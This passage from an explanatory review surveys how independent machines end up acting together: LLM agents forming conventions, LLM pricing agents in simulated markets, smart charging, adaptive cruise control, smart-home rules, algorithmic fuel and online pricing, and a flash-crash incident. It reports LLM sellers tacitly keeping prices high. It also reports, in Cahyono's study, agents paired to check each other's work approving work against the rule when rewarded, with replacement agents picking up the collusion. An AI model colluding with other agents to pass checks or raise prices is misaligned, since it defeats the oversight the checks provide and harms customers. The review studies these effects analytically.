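A later paper, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), studied large groups by replacing the models with simple simulated agents that chose words with the same probabilities. According to the summary in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, the shared preference grows stronger as the group grows, and above a certain size, every group that reaches agreement settles on the same word. If that holds for real models, one could predict a large group's convention from the model alone.

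*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models, two of which never formed a convention. For seven of the others, it could estimate what share of a group must be committed dissenters to overturn a convention. The share was 20% for two models and 30% or more for five, compared with 21 to 25% for people. Results from human groups are therefore an uncertain guide to groups of agents.

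### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, also removed the reward. They assigned half the agents one meaningless option and half another, each labelled with a single letter. One at a time, agents with no memory of earlier rounds then saw a list of everyone else's choices and said which option they supported. They tested ten models in groups of up to 1,000 agents.

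For nine of the ten models, the chance of choosing the first option closely followed one formula:

chance = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × m)]

Here m is the number of agents supporting the first option minus the number supporting the other, divided by the size of the group. The function tanh gives an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Physicists use the same formula to describe how atoms in a magnet tend to line up with one another.

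Suppose 30 agents out of 50 support the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 1, the next agent picks that option about 60% of the time, which maintains the lead. If β is 2, the probability is about 69% and the lead tends to grow. If β is 0.5, it is about 55% and the lead tends to shrink.

A group needs a stronger majority force to reach full agreement than to widen the majority's lead, because a few agents may keep choosing the other option. De Marzo and colleagues put the threshold for full agreement at about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. At that threshold, a group that almost agrees has about one dissenter on average, so complete agreement soon happens by chance. The threshold rises as the group grows, while the majority force falls for most models. Once the force drops below the threshold, agreement becomes extremely slow.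 This happened at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents.

*Science Advances* published the study in 2026, but the models it tested date from 2023 and 2024. The time GPT-4 Turbo needed with 1,000 agents comes from a single run. The main prompt described the other agents as "your friends", although the more advanced models behaved much the same with other wordings.

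A larger limitation is that the choice had no consequences. The formula also stopped fitting when the researchers labelled the options "yes" and "no", because the models strongly preferred "yes". De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the study shows "a basic ingredient is in place", but doesn't show that agents can yet cooperate on complicated work. The agents did respond to one another, so this was more than correlated behaviour. But they had a list of everyone's current choices, which makes following the majority very easy and which few real machines have.

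### Markets with different models

Almost all of these groups consisted of copies of one model. Competing shops are likely to use different models, as are the makers of chargers and cars. *Who Leads and Who Collects* therefore put the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek in a market with four sellers, with step-by-step reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The agents could see past prices but could not communicate. Each of 11 combinations ran 20 times for 200 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

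The profit gain in the table uses the same scale as for Q-learning, where 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. In the mixed pairs, two sellers used each model.

| Models in the market | Profit gain | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
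| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 of 20 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

A low profit gain can result from excessive prices as well as from competition. In the GPT markets, prices mostly drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying. Sellers earned less than they would have by competing, and customers were worse off than under a cartel.

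The results depend heavily on the price at which each model starts and when it stops adjusting. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices fell over the first 30 rounds as rivals undercut them, then hardly moved, so markets with Gemini tended to settle at a higher price. In four of the Gemini-only runs, prices stayed at 3.00. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition.

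Retaliation is a poor explanation for the high prices. After round 30, a Gemini seller that a rival had just undercut lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller only 18%. Much as in the audit of Q-learning, prices stayed high with little threat to support them. Sellers that guessed a high opening price and then rarely changed it, out of inertia, would produce a similar pattern. A pilot pricing game in *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) could not distinguish lasting collusion from inertia either, because new agents did not price competitively to begin with.

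When Gemini and DeepSeek sellers shared a market, Gemini raised the price but DeepSeek gained more. The Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79, and this six-cent difference was enough to give DeepSeek a profit gain of 0.87 and Gemini one of 0.59. Across the markets that paired two models, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In markets with one seller of each model, Claude came slightly ahead of DeepSeek. An authority looking for the seller that led prices up would find one that profited less than its followers, and the seller with the highest profit might never have led a price rise.

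Mixing models did not reliably make markets more competitive. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The market with one of each model was the most competitive, and its customers got nearly all the benefit of competition, but 3 of its 20 runs still ended close to monopoly profits. Only this combination's difference from single-model markets remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and only on one of the two tests used. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

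A single model can keep prices across a whole market from settling. Prices settled in 102 of the 120 runs without GPT, but in only 11 of the 100 runs with it. The GPT sellers kept moving a little towards their rivals' prices and the rivals responded, so prices kept changing. The exact ranking of the models probably won't last, since developers replace them every few months and larger versions may behave differently.

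Other differences between sellers may matter more than who made the model. Keppo and colleagues changed one thing at a time, with ten runs for each change. When one of the two agents cared only about immediate profit, the price rise was 10% instead of 22%. When one could not see its rival's past prices, the rise was 7%. When an agent competed against a Q-learning program, prices never settled and ended between 2% and 8% above the competitive level. But when a large model was paired with a smaller one, the larger model took the lead, the smaller one followed, and the rise was still 21%.

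Keppo and colleagues understated how much collusion remained when they added sellers. They reported prices 11% above the competitive level for four agents and 3% above it for five, which made the collusion seem to end, but their baseline was the competitive price for two sellers, about 1.47. With four sellers, the competitive price would be about 1.33, as in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. The four agents' price of 1.63 was about 23% above that.

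A new agent from another developer may also adopt an existing arrangement. Cahyono had pairs of agents check each other's work under a rule they could not satisfy, with a reward that favoured approving the work anyway. Once a pair had begun to approve work against the rule, Cahyono replaced one agent with a new one running a different model. While the reward continued, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. When both agents were new, in the same combinations of models, it appeared in 38 of 90. Replacing one partner in a pair of Q-learning programs usually brought prices down, but here the remaining agent kept approving work against the rule, and the new agent often came to do the same.

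## Tests on real chargers, cars and smart homes

Experiments with pricing programs and language-model agents take place in software. Chargers, cars and home devices also affect one another through cables, roads and rooms, which simulations often simplify. Researchers have tested these machines in homes, on test tracks and on public roads, though usually in small numbers.

### A night-time peak from 96 homes

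*Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs* (Samende, Akshaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a British trial of 96 households with electric cars. The company ev.energy acted as the aggregator, a firm that manages many customers' devices together. Its software scheduled each car to charge during the cheapest hours of the household's tariff, typically between 23:30 and 05:30, without accounting for the load on local cables and transformers.

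The homes were too scattered to share a transformer, so the researchers used the recorded charging in simulations of two local networks, one with 120 homes and one with 205. They varied the share of homes with electric cars from 10% to 80%, the size of the transformer, and how close the cars were to it.

When fewer than about 20% of homes had a car, charging spread across the cheap hours and made little difference. At 20 to 30%, a new peak formed at about 01:00 that roughly matched the usual evening peak. Above 30%, or 36 cars in the smaller network, the new peak exceeded the evening one. At most it was four times as high, or 2.4 times in the version with the smallest transformer. The voltage also dipped in the early morning and became less even across the three phases, the separate circuits that carry a local network's power. Bayram, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Phase Imbalance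 in Smart Charging of Multiple EVs*, attribute uneven loading mainly to differences in charging rates and to the mix of single-phase and three-phase charging.

The peak came an hour and a half after the cheap period began, when the aggregator's own price structure treated charging as cheapest. So the households shared a scheduling program as well as similar tariffs. Their behaviour was correlated, but unlike in a district where every owner sets a charger separately, one company was scheduling all 96 cars. It could have staggered them, but its program minimised only the customers' bills.

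Network companies usually size their equipment for the evening peak. Samende and colleagues conclude that tariffs alone can't protect local networks, and that charging also has to respond to the local load. They propose that network operators pay aggregators to spread charging out, but they don't report how much this would lower the peak.

Unlike the simulations that Hirth reviewed, the trial recorded when cars actually charged under commercial software, though the strain on the transformers was still simulated. The threshold of 30% was the same in every version of both networks, which Samende and colleagues take as a sign that the problem could be universal. But some agreement was to be expected, because every version used charging data from the same 96 homes, and a bigger transformer doesn't change when cars charge. The trial also compared smart charging with ordinary evening demand, not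 with the load the same cars would have added by charging as soon as they got home. It therefore shows that smart charging can create a new peak, but not that smart charging is worse than charging on arrival.

### How a slowdown grows along a line of cars

Adaptive cruise control lets a car follow the one ahead without the driver using the pedals. A sensor, usually radar, measures the distance and the difference in speed, and the system accelerates or brakes to keep the gap the driver has chosen. These cars respond to one another, like the routers that synchronized and unlike the chargers.

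When a car slows down, the car behind it takes a moment to react and gets too close. It then has to drive slower than the first car for a while to restore the gap. The next car faces a larger slowdown and does the same. Engineers call a line of cars string stable if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car, and string unstable if it grows.

If every car multiplies a change in speed by the same factor g, then:

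change at the nth follower = gⁿ × change at the first car

If g is 1.2, the tenth follower's change in speed is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times the first car's, so if the first car slows by 5 mph, the tenth follower slows by 31 mph. An engineer who tested only one car behind another would see a 5 mph slowdown grow to 6 mph, which looks harmless. If g is 0.9, the tenth follower's change is only about a third of the first car's.

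The factor depends on how the system reacts. A common model of adaptive cruise control is:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

The desired gap is a fixed distance plus T seconds of travel at the car's own speed, and k₁ and k₂ measure how strongly the car reacts to errors in distance and speed. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, give a general condition for string stability. For this model, without any delay in the sensors, the condition becomes:

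k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

A longer time gap and a stronger reaction both help, but a strong reaction makes the ride jerky. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that manufacturers have put comfort and smooth driving first, which makes their systems slow to respond.

### Tests of cars on sale

Tests of three cars in 2003 and further tests in 2014 had suggested that commercial systems were unstable, according to *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019). Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues reported the first clear finding across a range of ordinary cars in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019). They drove seven different 2018 cars from two manufacturers for more than 1,200 miles in total, each behind a lead car that changed speed on a schedule. They then fitted the model described above, with an added delay, to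 each car at its shortest and longest gap settings.

All seven cars were string unstable at both settings. With the fitted values, the left side of the condition is between 0.30 and 0.89, below the required 2 even without accounting for the delays.

Gunter and colleagues tested one of the models in a real line of cars. Seven identical cars, all set to the shortest following gap, followed a lead car at 50 mph. When the lead car slowed to 44 mph, each follower braked harder than the one ahead. The last dropped below 25 mph, the minimum for its cruise control, which switched off and returned control to the driver. The 6 mph slowdown had grown to 25 mph, an average increase by a factor of about 1.23 per car.

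In a simulation with the fitted model, the last car slowed only to about 34 mph, so the real line was less stable than the model predicted. The earlier study of a single luxury electric car was even more optimistic. Gunter and colleagues report that its simulations suggested an unstable system might reduce some disturbances in lines of up to 15 cars. Only the road test showed how far the simulations understated the problem. But it covered just one car model, and others may differ. In simulated lines with the shortest gap, one SUV's cruise control cut out once the line had more than four cars, while a hybrid hatchback's kept working in lines of up to 15.

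Real traffic mixes makes. Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021), in *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, lined up ten cars from seven brands in several different orders at a test site in Hungary. Each car used its own maker's software, and no common protocol linked them. On a nearly flat circular track, at 30 to 40 km/h, the results depended on the gap setting:

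| Gap setting | Size of the disturbance, first follower to last | Drop in traffic flow after one slowdown of 20 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | more than doubled | 407 cars an hour |
| Medium | stayed about the same | 106 cars an hour |
| Long | fell by almost half | 4 cars an hour |

The long setting damped disturbances but took up more road, so those lines consistently carried the fewest cars per hour. Only the short setting matched the flow of human drivers, about 2,000 cars an hour, and it lost much of that advantage after a large slowdown. The short setting also used more energy, and at 40 km/h the cars at the back of the line needed up to 71% more energy at the wheels than the lead car.

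On a second track, with slopes and bends, the lines were unstable at every setting. Even when the lead car held a nearly constant speed, a change from downhill to uphill was enough to start a wave. In one run with short gaps, the first car slowed to 26 km/h and the last to almost 10. Drivers or automatic emergency brakes had to step in several times during the tests. One car, a Toyota RAV4, seemed to damp disturbances on both tracks at all settings, but Ciuffo and colleagues caution that its place in the line may have affected the result.

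These tests took place at low speeds on closed tracks. Ciuffo and colleagues also describe a test by Knoop and colleagues in which seven cars from four makes drove almost 500 km in a line on public roads. When every car used adaptive cruise control, this line became unstable too, and at times risked rear-end collisions.

No manufacturer intended these waves. At the time of the Hungarian tests, adaptive cruise control counted as a comfort feature, and makers did not have to show that it damped disturbances. When a driver chooses the short gap, the hard braking happens several cars behind.

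It is less certain that people drive better. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Hefei, China, in which small disturbances died away along a line of 25 human drivers. In the paper's simulations of cruise control, similar disturbances grew into stop-and-go waves, and fuel use was 2.7 to 5 times as high. But this compares real people with simulated machines, because nobody has collected comparable data from many cars using adaptive cruise control in ordinary traffic. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which human drivers also caused a traffic jam, when 22 of them drove on a circular track without any obstacle or accident.

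More highly automated cars may have the same weakness. In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) fitted a driving model to recordings of human-driven and automated cars, then simulated traffic with different mixtures of the two. In most conditions, automated cars were more likely than human-driven ones to amplify slow disturbances, and the effect built up when several drove in a row. But at medium and high speeds, they also increased the number of cars the road could carry. The amplification is a prediction of the fitted model, because the researchers cut the recordings into four-second clips, which are too short to show a slow wave building up.

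### Cars that exchange messages

A car that relies on radar can react only after the car ahead has begun to slow, but with a data link, the car ahead can send a signal that it is braking. The European truck project ENSEMBLE lists earlier warning of emergency braking and better damping of shockwaves among the benefits.

The most direct comparison is a 2014 experiment by Milanés and Shladover, which Korbmacher and colleagues summarise. Four cars drove with ordinary adaptive cruise control and then with a version that exchanged messages. The line was string stable only when the cars exchanged messages. In a 2010 test, messages also let cars follow 0.6 seconds apart (about 17 metres at 100 km/h), compared with 1.1 to 2.2 seconds for ordinary systems.

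In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles*, Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) fitted small groups of different production cars, some with combustion engines and some hybrids, with a system for setting off together at traffic lights. Each car received messages only from the one directly ahead. The cars stayed less than 3 metres apart, with spacing errors under 20 centimetres as they set off.

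Messages between cars don't guarantee stability on their own. Massow and colleagues kept the distance between cars fixed instead of letting it increase with speed. This fits more cars through a green light but allows disturbances to grow from one car to the next, so they limit the length of the line. Each car sends the one behind it the number of cars ahead, and the next car adds one. When the count exceeds the limit, that car switches to a gap that increases with its speed, which splits the line. If the designers could tolerate a disturbance that doubled, growth by a factor of 1.05 per car would allow 14 followers, but 1.2 would allow only three.

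The cars in a line like this need a common protocol, which is harder to arrange between competing makers. TNO's *Safer European roads thanks to breakthrough in truck platooning* (2021) reports that trucks from seven manufacturers drove in a fully coordinated line for the first time that September, in Barcelona. According to the transport organisation ERTICO, the project developed its own protocol and tested it first with each maker's trucks separately, then with three brands together and finally with all seven. This cooperation was designed, and it shows that rival makers can build to the same rules, but not how such trucks would affect traffic in which most vehicles send no messages.

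Most cars are likely to remain in that position for some time. *Experimental investigation of the multianticipation mechanism* describes market adoption of connected vehicles as "struggling". A car could instead respond to more than one vehicle ahead. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control* that this can make cruise control string stable without any messages.

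### Home rules that set each other off

Smart homes run on rules of the form "if this happens, do that". Services such as IFTTT and SmartThings let people with no programming experience write them, as *Proactive Detection of Physical Inter-rule Vulnerabilities in IoT Services* (2024) explains. Two rules that are harmless alone can cause harm when the action of one triggers the other.

*A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) gives an example with two rules. One turns on a heater if the temperature falls below 10°C, and the other opens a window if it rises above 28°C. Neither rule mentions the other's device, but the heater can warm the room past 28°C, which opens the window. If this happens while nobody is home, the house is left with a window open and perhaps the heater still running.

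*Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) describes how a device can alter a sensor's reading by changing conditions in the home, such as temperature, light and humidity. One device can therefore trigger another without a data link, unlike the chargers on the night tariff, which do not trigger each other.

Longer chains are harder to spot. In an example from *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (2021), a resident leaves home and sets the house to "away", which starts a robot vacuum, and a motion sensor detects it. A rule meant for the resident's return then turns on the lights and unlocks the patio door. Another rule sets the heater, and the rising temperature may trigger a rule that opens the windows.

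*SHACR* (2026) describes a similar case with three rules at an apartment entrance. A robot vacuum passes a motion sensor on its scheduled round, a rule records that somebody is present, and the apartment ends up unsecured, although no single rule is at fault.

Checking for such chains by hand quickly becomes impractical as rules are added. A home with 20 rules has 380 ways for one rule to trigger another, and 6,840 chains of three different rules to check. Most are physically impossible, but the resident would have to work out which. This is a borderline case of uncontrolled cooperation, because one household usually operates all the devices. But the rules may come from several app developers as well as the residents, and perhaps none of them has considered the whole set.

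Software can search for possible chains by comparing each rule's action with the other rules' triggers. The rules people actually use limit how many chains are likely. *Analysis of IFTTT Recipes to Study How Humans Use Internet-of-Things (IoT) Devices* (2021) sorted 2,648 smart-home rules by trigger and action. Among rules that control room temperature, 37.2% respond to a voice command. A heater can't trigger these rules, although they can start a chain by turning the heater on.

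Other conditions must also be met before a possible chain causes harm. Both rules have to run in the same home, and the heater has to be strong enough to bring the room to 28°C. If a thermostat switches it off at 21°C, the window stays shut. The number of possible chains in a public collection of rules is therefore weak evidence of how many windows open by mistake. The two vacuum examples show how a door could end up unlocked, but neither describes an actual burglary.

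Tests with physical devices can narrow this gap by checking whether the heater warms the sensor enough, or whether the vacuum is tall enough to trip the motion detector. But the result may change if somebody moves the sensor to another wall, so tests in a few homes can confirm that a chain is possible without showing how common it is.

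## What fuel-price and online-shop records show

Since August 2013, Germany's petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government office in real time. The authorities were worried about tacit collusion and high prices, so the office passes the data to apps and navigation systems that help drivers find cheap fuel. The rule also gave economists a record of almost every pump price in the country, from about 15,000 stations. But it lets stations see one another's current prices too, which is one of the conditions that help sellers keep prices high.

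Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used this record for the first study of how competition changed when sellers across a real market adopted pricing software. Their data run from January 2016 to December 2018, and trade publications reported that such software became widely available in Germany in 2017. The main outcome they measured was the margin, which is a station's price minus the wholesale price.

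### Working out who had the software

No public list shows which stations use pricing software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in four aspects of each station's pricing: how often it changes its price each day, how fast it responds to a rival's change, how strongly it reacts to crude oil price shocks, and how strongly it reacts to local weather. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, describe the method in an article with the same title.

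For each sign, a statistical test compares the station's behaviour before and after every possible week and picks the week with the sharpest break. Because a single break could have many causes, such as a new manager, the researchers counted a station as an adopter only if at least two signs showed breaks within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified. Most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, as the software was coming onto the market, which is good evidence that the method detects something real.

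### Brand headquarters as an instrument

A simple comparison of stations that bought the software with those that didn't could mislead. An ambitious manager might buy it and also raise margins in other ways, or a station might buy it because local business was already getting worse.

Economists deal with this by finding an instrument, something that makes adoption more likely but doesn't otherwise affect the result. Here the instrument was the brand headquarters' decision on whether to adopt. A headquarters can subsidise new technology at its stations, as some did with electronic payment, and its decision is unlikely to depend on the manager or location of any one station. Headquarters didn't announce these decisions either, so the researchers substituted the share of each brand's stations that appeared to have adopted.

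Suppose, for example, that 60% of brand X's stations and 20% of brand Y's adopt the software, and the average margin rises by 0.4 cents a litre more at X than at Y. If the software is the only reason for the difference, 40 extra adopters in every hundred stations raised the average by 0.4 cents, so each adopter's margin must have risen by 1 cent a litre.

The word "only" is the weak point, because if brand X also changed its pricing policy in 2017, the estimated effect of the software would include the effect of that change. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) checked their result with a different instrument, the quality of local broadband. Cloud-based software needs good broadband, and fuel brands don't control its quality. The estimates were similar, though somewhat larger.

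### Margins rose only where stations had rivals

Adoption raised margins only at stations with competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted.

The 2021 draft treated each postcode area as a market. In markets with two stations, margins and prices stayed the same when only one station adopted pricing software. When both did, the average margin rose by 3.2 cents a litre and the average price by 4 cents, which adds €2 to the price of filling a 50-litre tank.

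The size of the effect changed as the researchers revised their work. The working paper that Assad and the others issued in 2020 had lower figures than the article the journal accepted, which Clark and Ershov summarise:

| Version | Rise in margins after adoption | Rise where every station adopted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 working paper | 9%, only in markets with competitors | 28%, two stations |
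| January 2021 draft | 9% | 38%, two stations |
| Accepted article | about 15% | almost 40%, two or three stations |

The 2021 draft also used three signs of adoption instead of four, and counted about 30% of stations as adopters. The estimates therefore depend on how one identifies adopters, but the contrast between stations with and without rivals appears in every version.

### Better forecasts or weaker competition

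In the 2021 draft, stations with no rivals in their postcode had no statistically significant rise in margins after adopting pricing software, and their highest prices fell. If the software raised margins elsewhere without weakening competition, for example by predicting demand better, these stations should have benefited too. Some of them may have a rival across the postcode boundary, but that would tend to make stations with and without rivals look more alike, so it can't easily explain why they differ.

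Margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the pricing programs. This delay is also hard to explain by better predictions, which should help from the start. The 2021 draft treats it as a sign that the programs were learning not to compete, and cites the long training times in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. The comparison is loose, because even at 20 price changes a day, a year allows only about 7,300 rounds, while the simulated Q-learners needed around a million. Commercial programs first train on past data, which may account for some of the gap. Because of the delay, the data cover only about six months of higher margins for stations that adopted in mid-2017.

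Once both stations in a market had adopted pricing programs, each also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This looks like the retaliation that sustains high prices in a repeated game. However, the prices would look the same whether a program had learned this response by trial and error or a programmer had written a rule to match every cut. Researchers can't use pump-price records to freeze the programs and test them against chosen rivals, as they could in simulations.

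The prices also don't show what the owners intended. Clark and Ershov write that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any fuel brand or software company in the study.

### Mistakes about who adopted

The list of adopters probably includes some stations that had no software and omits some that did. Random errors like these would reduce the difference between markets where one station adopted and markets where all did, so they are unlikely to have created it.

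Mistakes in measuring adoption could still exaggerate the size of the effect. In the invented example, suppose they shrink the measured gap in adoption between the two brands from 40 percentage points to 30. The same 0.4 cents then implies a rise of 1.3 cents per adopter instead of 1. An instrument doesn't correct this error, so the 15% could be too high even if the direction is right.

Non-random mistakes in identifying adopters are a bigger problem. A local price war could make a station change its prices more often and respond faster to rivals, and the test would then count it as an adopter. Fast responses were one of the signs of adoption, so the finding that adopters respond quickly to price cuts partly follows from the definition. But the definition doesn't explain why they responded faster to cuts and not to rises.

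### One supplier for several rivals

Rival stations may also have bought their programs from the same company. *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington, 2024) reports that many German stations adopted software from one firm, a2i Systems. A supplier that serves several competitors could design its program to price less aggressively against other stations that use it.

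Harrington's analysis gives a reason why a software supplier might not design its program to raise prices. A station will pay no more for the software than the extra profit it brings. If the program charges high prices, the stations that buy it earn more, but a station that doesn't buy it gains even more by undercutting them. High prices therefore reduce what stations will pay for the software. If stations decide independently whether to buy, the supplier does best to keep the average price at the competitive level, however many customers it has.

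The result changes if the stations agree to buy the software together. The supplier then acts as the manager of a cartel, and the more sellers join, the higher the price it sets. The formulas in Harrington's model show the difference. Suppose that it costs each seller 1 to supply a unit, and that on average:

sales = 10 − 2 × own price + average price of rivals

| Share of sellers using the software | Average price if they decide independently | Users' average price if they agree | Other sellers' price if users agree |
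| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 4.00 | – | 4.00 |
| half | 4.00 | 4.51 | 4.07 |
| all | 4.00 | 5.50 | – |

Harrington proposes testing for an unlawful agreement by checking whether the average price charged by the software's users rises with the share of sellers that use it. German petrol stations meet this test, since their margins rose most where every station had adopted the software.

It doesn't follow that the stations had an agreement. Harrington's model leaves out programs that learn to retaliate, and programs from separate suppliers that had learned to match one another's cuts would also charge more where all the rivals used them. Harrington notes that nobody has yet documented such learned collusion in an actual market. The German figures fit both explanations, and researchers can't choose between them without knowing which station used which program. Clark and Ershov suggest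 that competition authorities carry out a census of petrol-pricing software to find out. (Harrington discloses that a defendant in a lawsuit over hotel pricing hired him after he had begun the study, but says that no outside party funded or reviewed it.)

A shared supplier of pricing software can hurt consumers even if the average price stays competitive. Harrington's earlier paper, *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, finds that such software makes prices follow demand more closely, which raises sellers' profits at consumers' expense. Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal (2026) add that sharing competitors' data harms consumers more when one supplier designs the software than when each seller designs its own.

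In a study of apartment rents by Calder-Wang and Kim that Harrington cites, rents in buildings with pricing software rose more in booms and fell more in busts than rents in other buildings. Rents were also higher in areas where more buildings used the software, even in buildings without it.

### Price wars and resets on Amazon

Pricing software can lower online prices at first. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* follows Amazon merchants who began to use repricing tools, which adjust a price whenever a rival's price changes. These merchants cut their prices by about 17%, and prices in their markets fell by about 10%.

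Companies that sell the tools then developed a way out of these price wars, called resetting. Suppose two merchants' programs are each set to undercut the other by one cent, and have driven the price of a product from $20 down to $12. At night, one program raises its price back to $20. The other still undercuts it by one cent, so its price rises to $19.99, and the slow decline begins again. Both merchants earn more over the cycle than they would by staying at $12.

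Resetting worked in markets with fewer than six serious competitors, where rivals' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4%. That rise would almost exactly reverse a 10% fall, though the two figures may come from different markets. Musolff's model predicts that the average price over a cycle will be the monopoly price, and that prices could rise much further if more merchants began resetting. But cycles were still rare in the data, even among products with at least one merchant using a repricing tool.

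These records are better evidence of intent than the German ones, because the tool companies designed resets to draw rivals' prices upwards. A merchant who turns resetting on has chosen to try to raise the market price. A rival may have chosen only to be a cent cheaper, but its price rises too.

Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, find that prices may instead be lower where programs both set prices and bid for advertisements. If sellers coordinate on lower bids, they spend less on advertising and can charge less.

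### Sellers that reprice at different speeds

Prices can also rise without retaliation, learning or resets. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) studied the prices of allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers in that category. Two of the retailers could change their prices once a week, one once a day, and two within the hour.

A slow shop knows that a fast one will respond to its new price almost at once and keep responding all week, so cutting its price wins few extra customers. Under the sales formula from the previous example, two shops that set their prices at the same time each charge 4.00 and earn 18. If the slow shop sets its price first and the fast one then picks its best reply, the slow shop charges 4.21 and earns 18.1, while the fast one charges 4.05 and earns 18.6. Both shops earn more, and their customers pay more. Neither shop is punishing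 the other, since each charges the price that earns it the most.

Brown and MacKay conclude that simple pricing programs can raise prices in this way even when sellers compete. Their simulation of unequal speed, based on the allergy-medicine data, produced higher prices at all five retailers. The records show how often the shops changed their prices, but the size of the price rise depends on the model.

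Sellers can pay for faster repricing, so two customers of the same supplier can reprice at different speeds. In a letter to Britain's competition regulator, MacKay and Brown describe a service that charges $249 a month to react to rivals within 90 seconds, or $79 a month to react hourly.

However, unequal speed doesn't explain the German petrol station results well. In the example, one fast shop is enough to raise both shops' prices, but margins didn't change when only one of two petrol stations adopted the software.

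### Germany's noon rule

Since 1 April 2026, Germany has allowed petrol stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they can still cut them at any time. Before that, stations changed their prices more than 20 times a day, in seven or eight cycles of rises and falls. The government introduced the rule after the Iran war drove up fuel costs.

*Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) used the same price database to compare the two weeks before the change with the two weeks after it. Petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, more than the 3.2 cents the 2021 draft found where both stations had adopted pricing software. Diesel margins showed no clear change.

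The rule makes cutting a price riskier, because a station that does so can't raise it again until the next noon. Jung and colleagues also point out that predictable prices may make tacit coordination easier. But drivers can now plan around the daily cycle, and between 4 a.m. and noon margins were lower than before the rule.

The rule took effect everywhere at once, so the study had no unaffected stations for comparison, and fuel markets were unusually turbulent that spring. The effect was strongest right after the change and then weakened, so two weeks of data can't show whether it lasted. The increase was about 1 cent smaller at the major brands than at small and independent stations. Since the study did not identify which stations used pricing software, it can't show whether programs responded to the rule differently from people.

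## Incidents in which machines acted together

Pump-price records cover thousands of petrol stations but can't show what any one program did. An incident report covers a single event, sometimes second by second, and often includes what the people in charge were trying to do. Five incidents have official or first-hand accounts: a stock-market crash, a dangerous rule for solar panels, a mid-air collision, driverless taxis that got stuck and made noise, and a break-in by AI agents. They fit the definition of uncontrolled cooperation to very different degrees.

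### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) points out that no news explained either move.

The machines involved were trading programs run by many firms. According to most accounts, the crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Each program read the same public list of offers to buy and sell, known as the order book, and each order or trade changed what the others read. The programs had no private link to one another.

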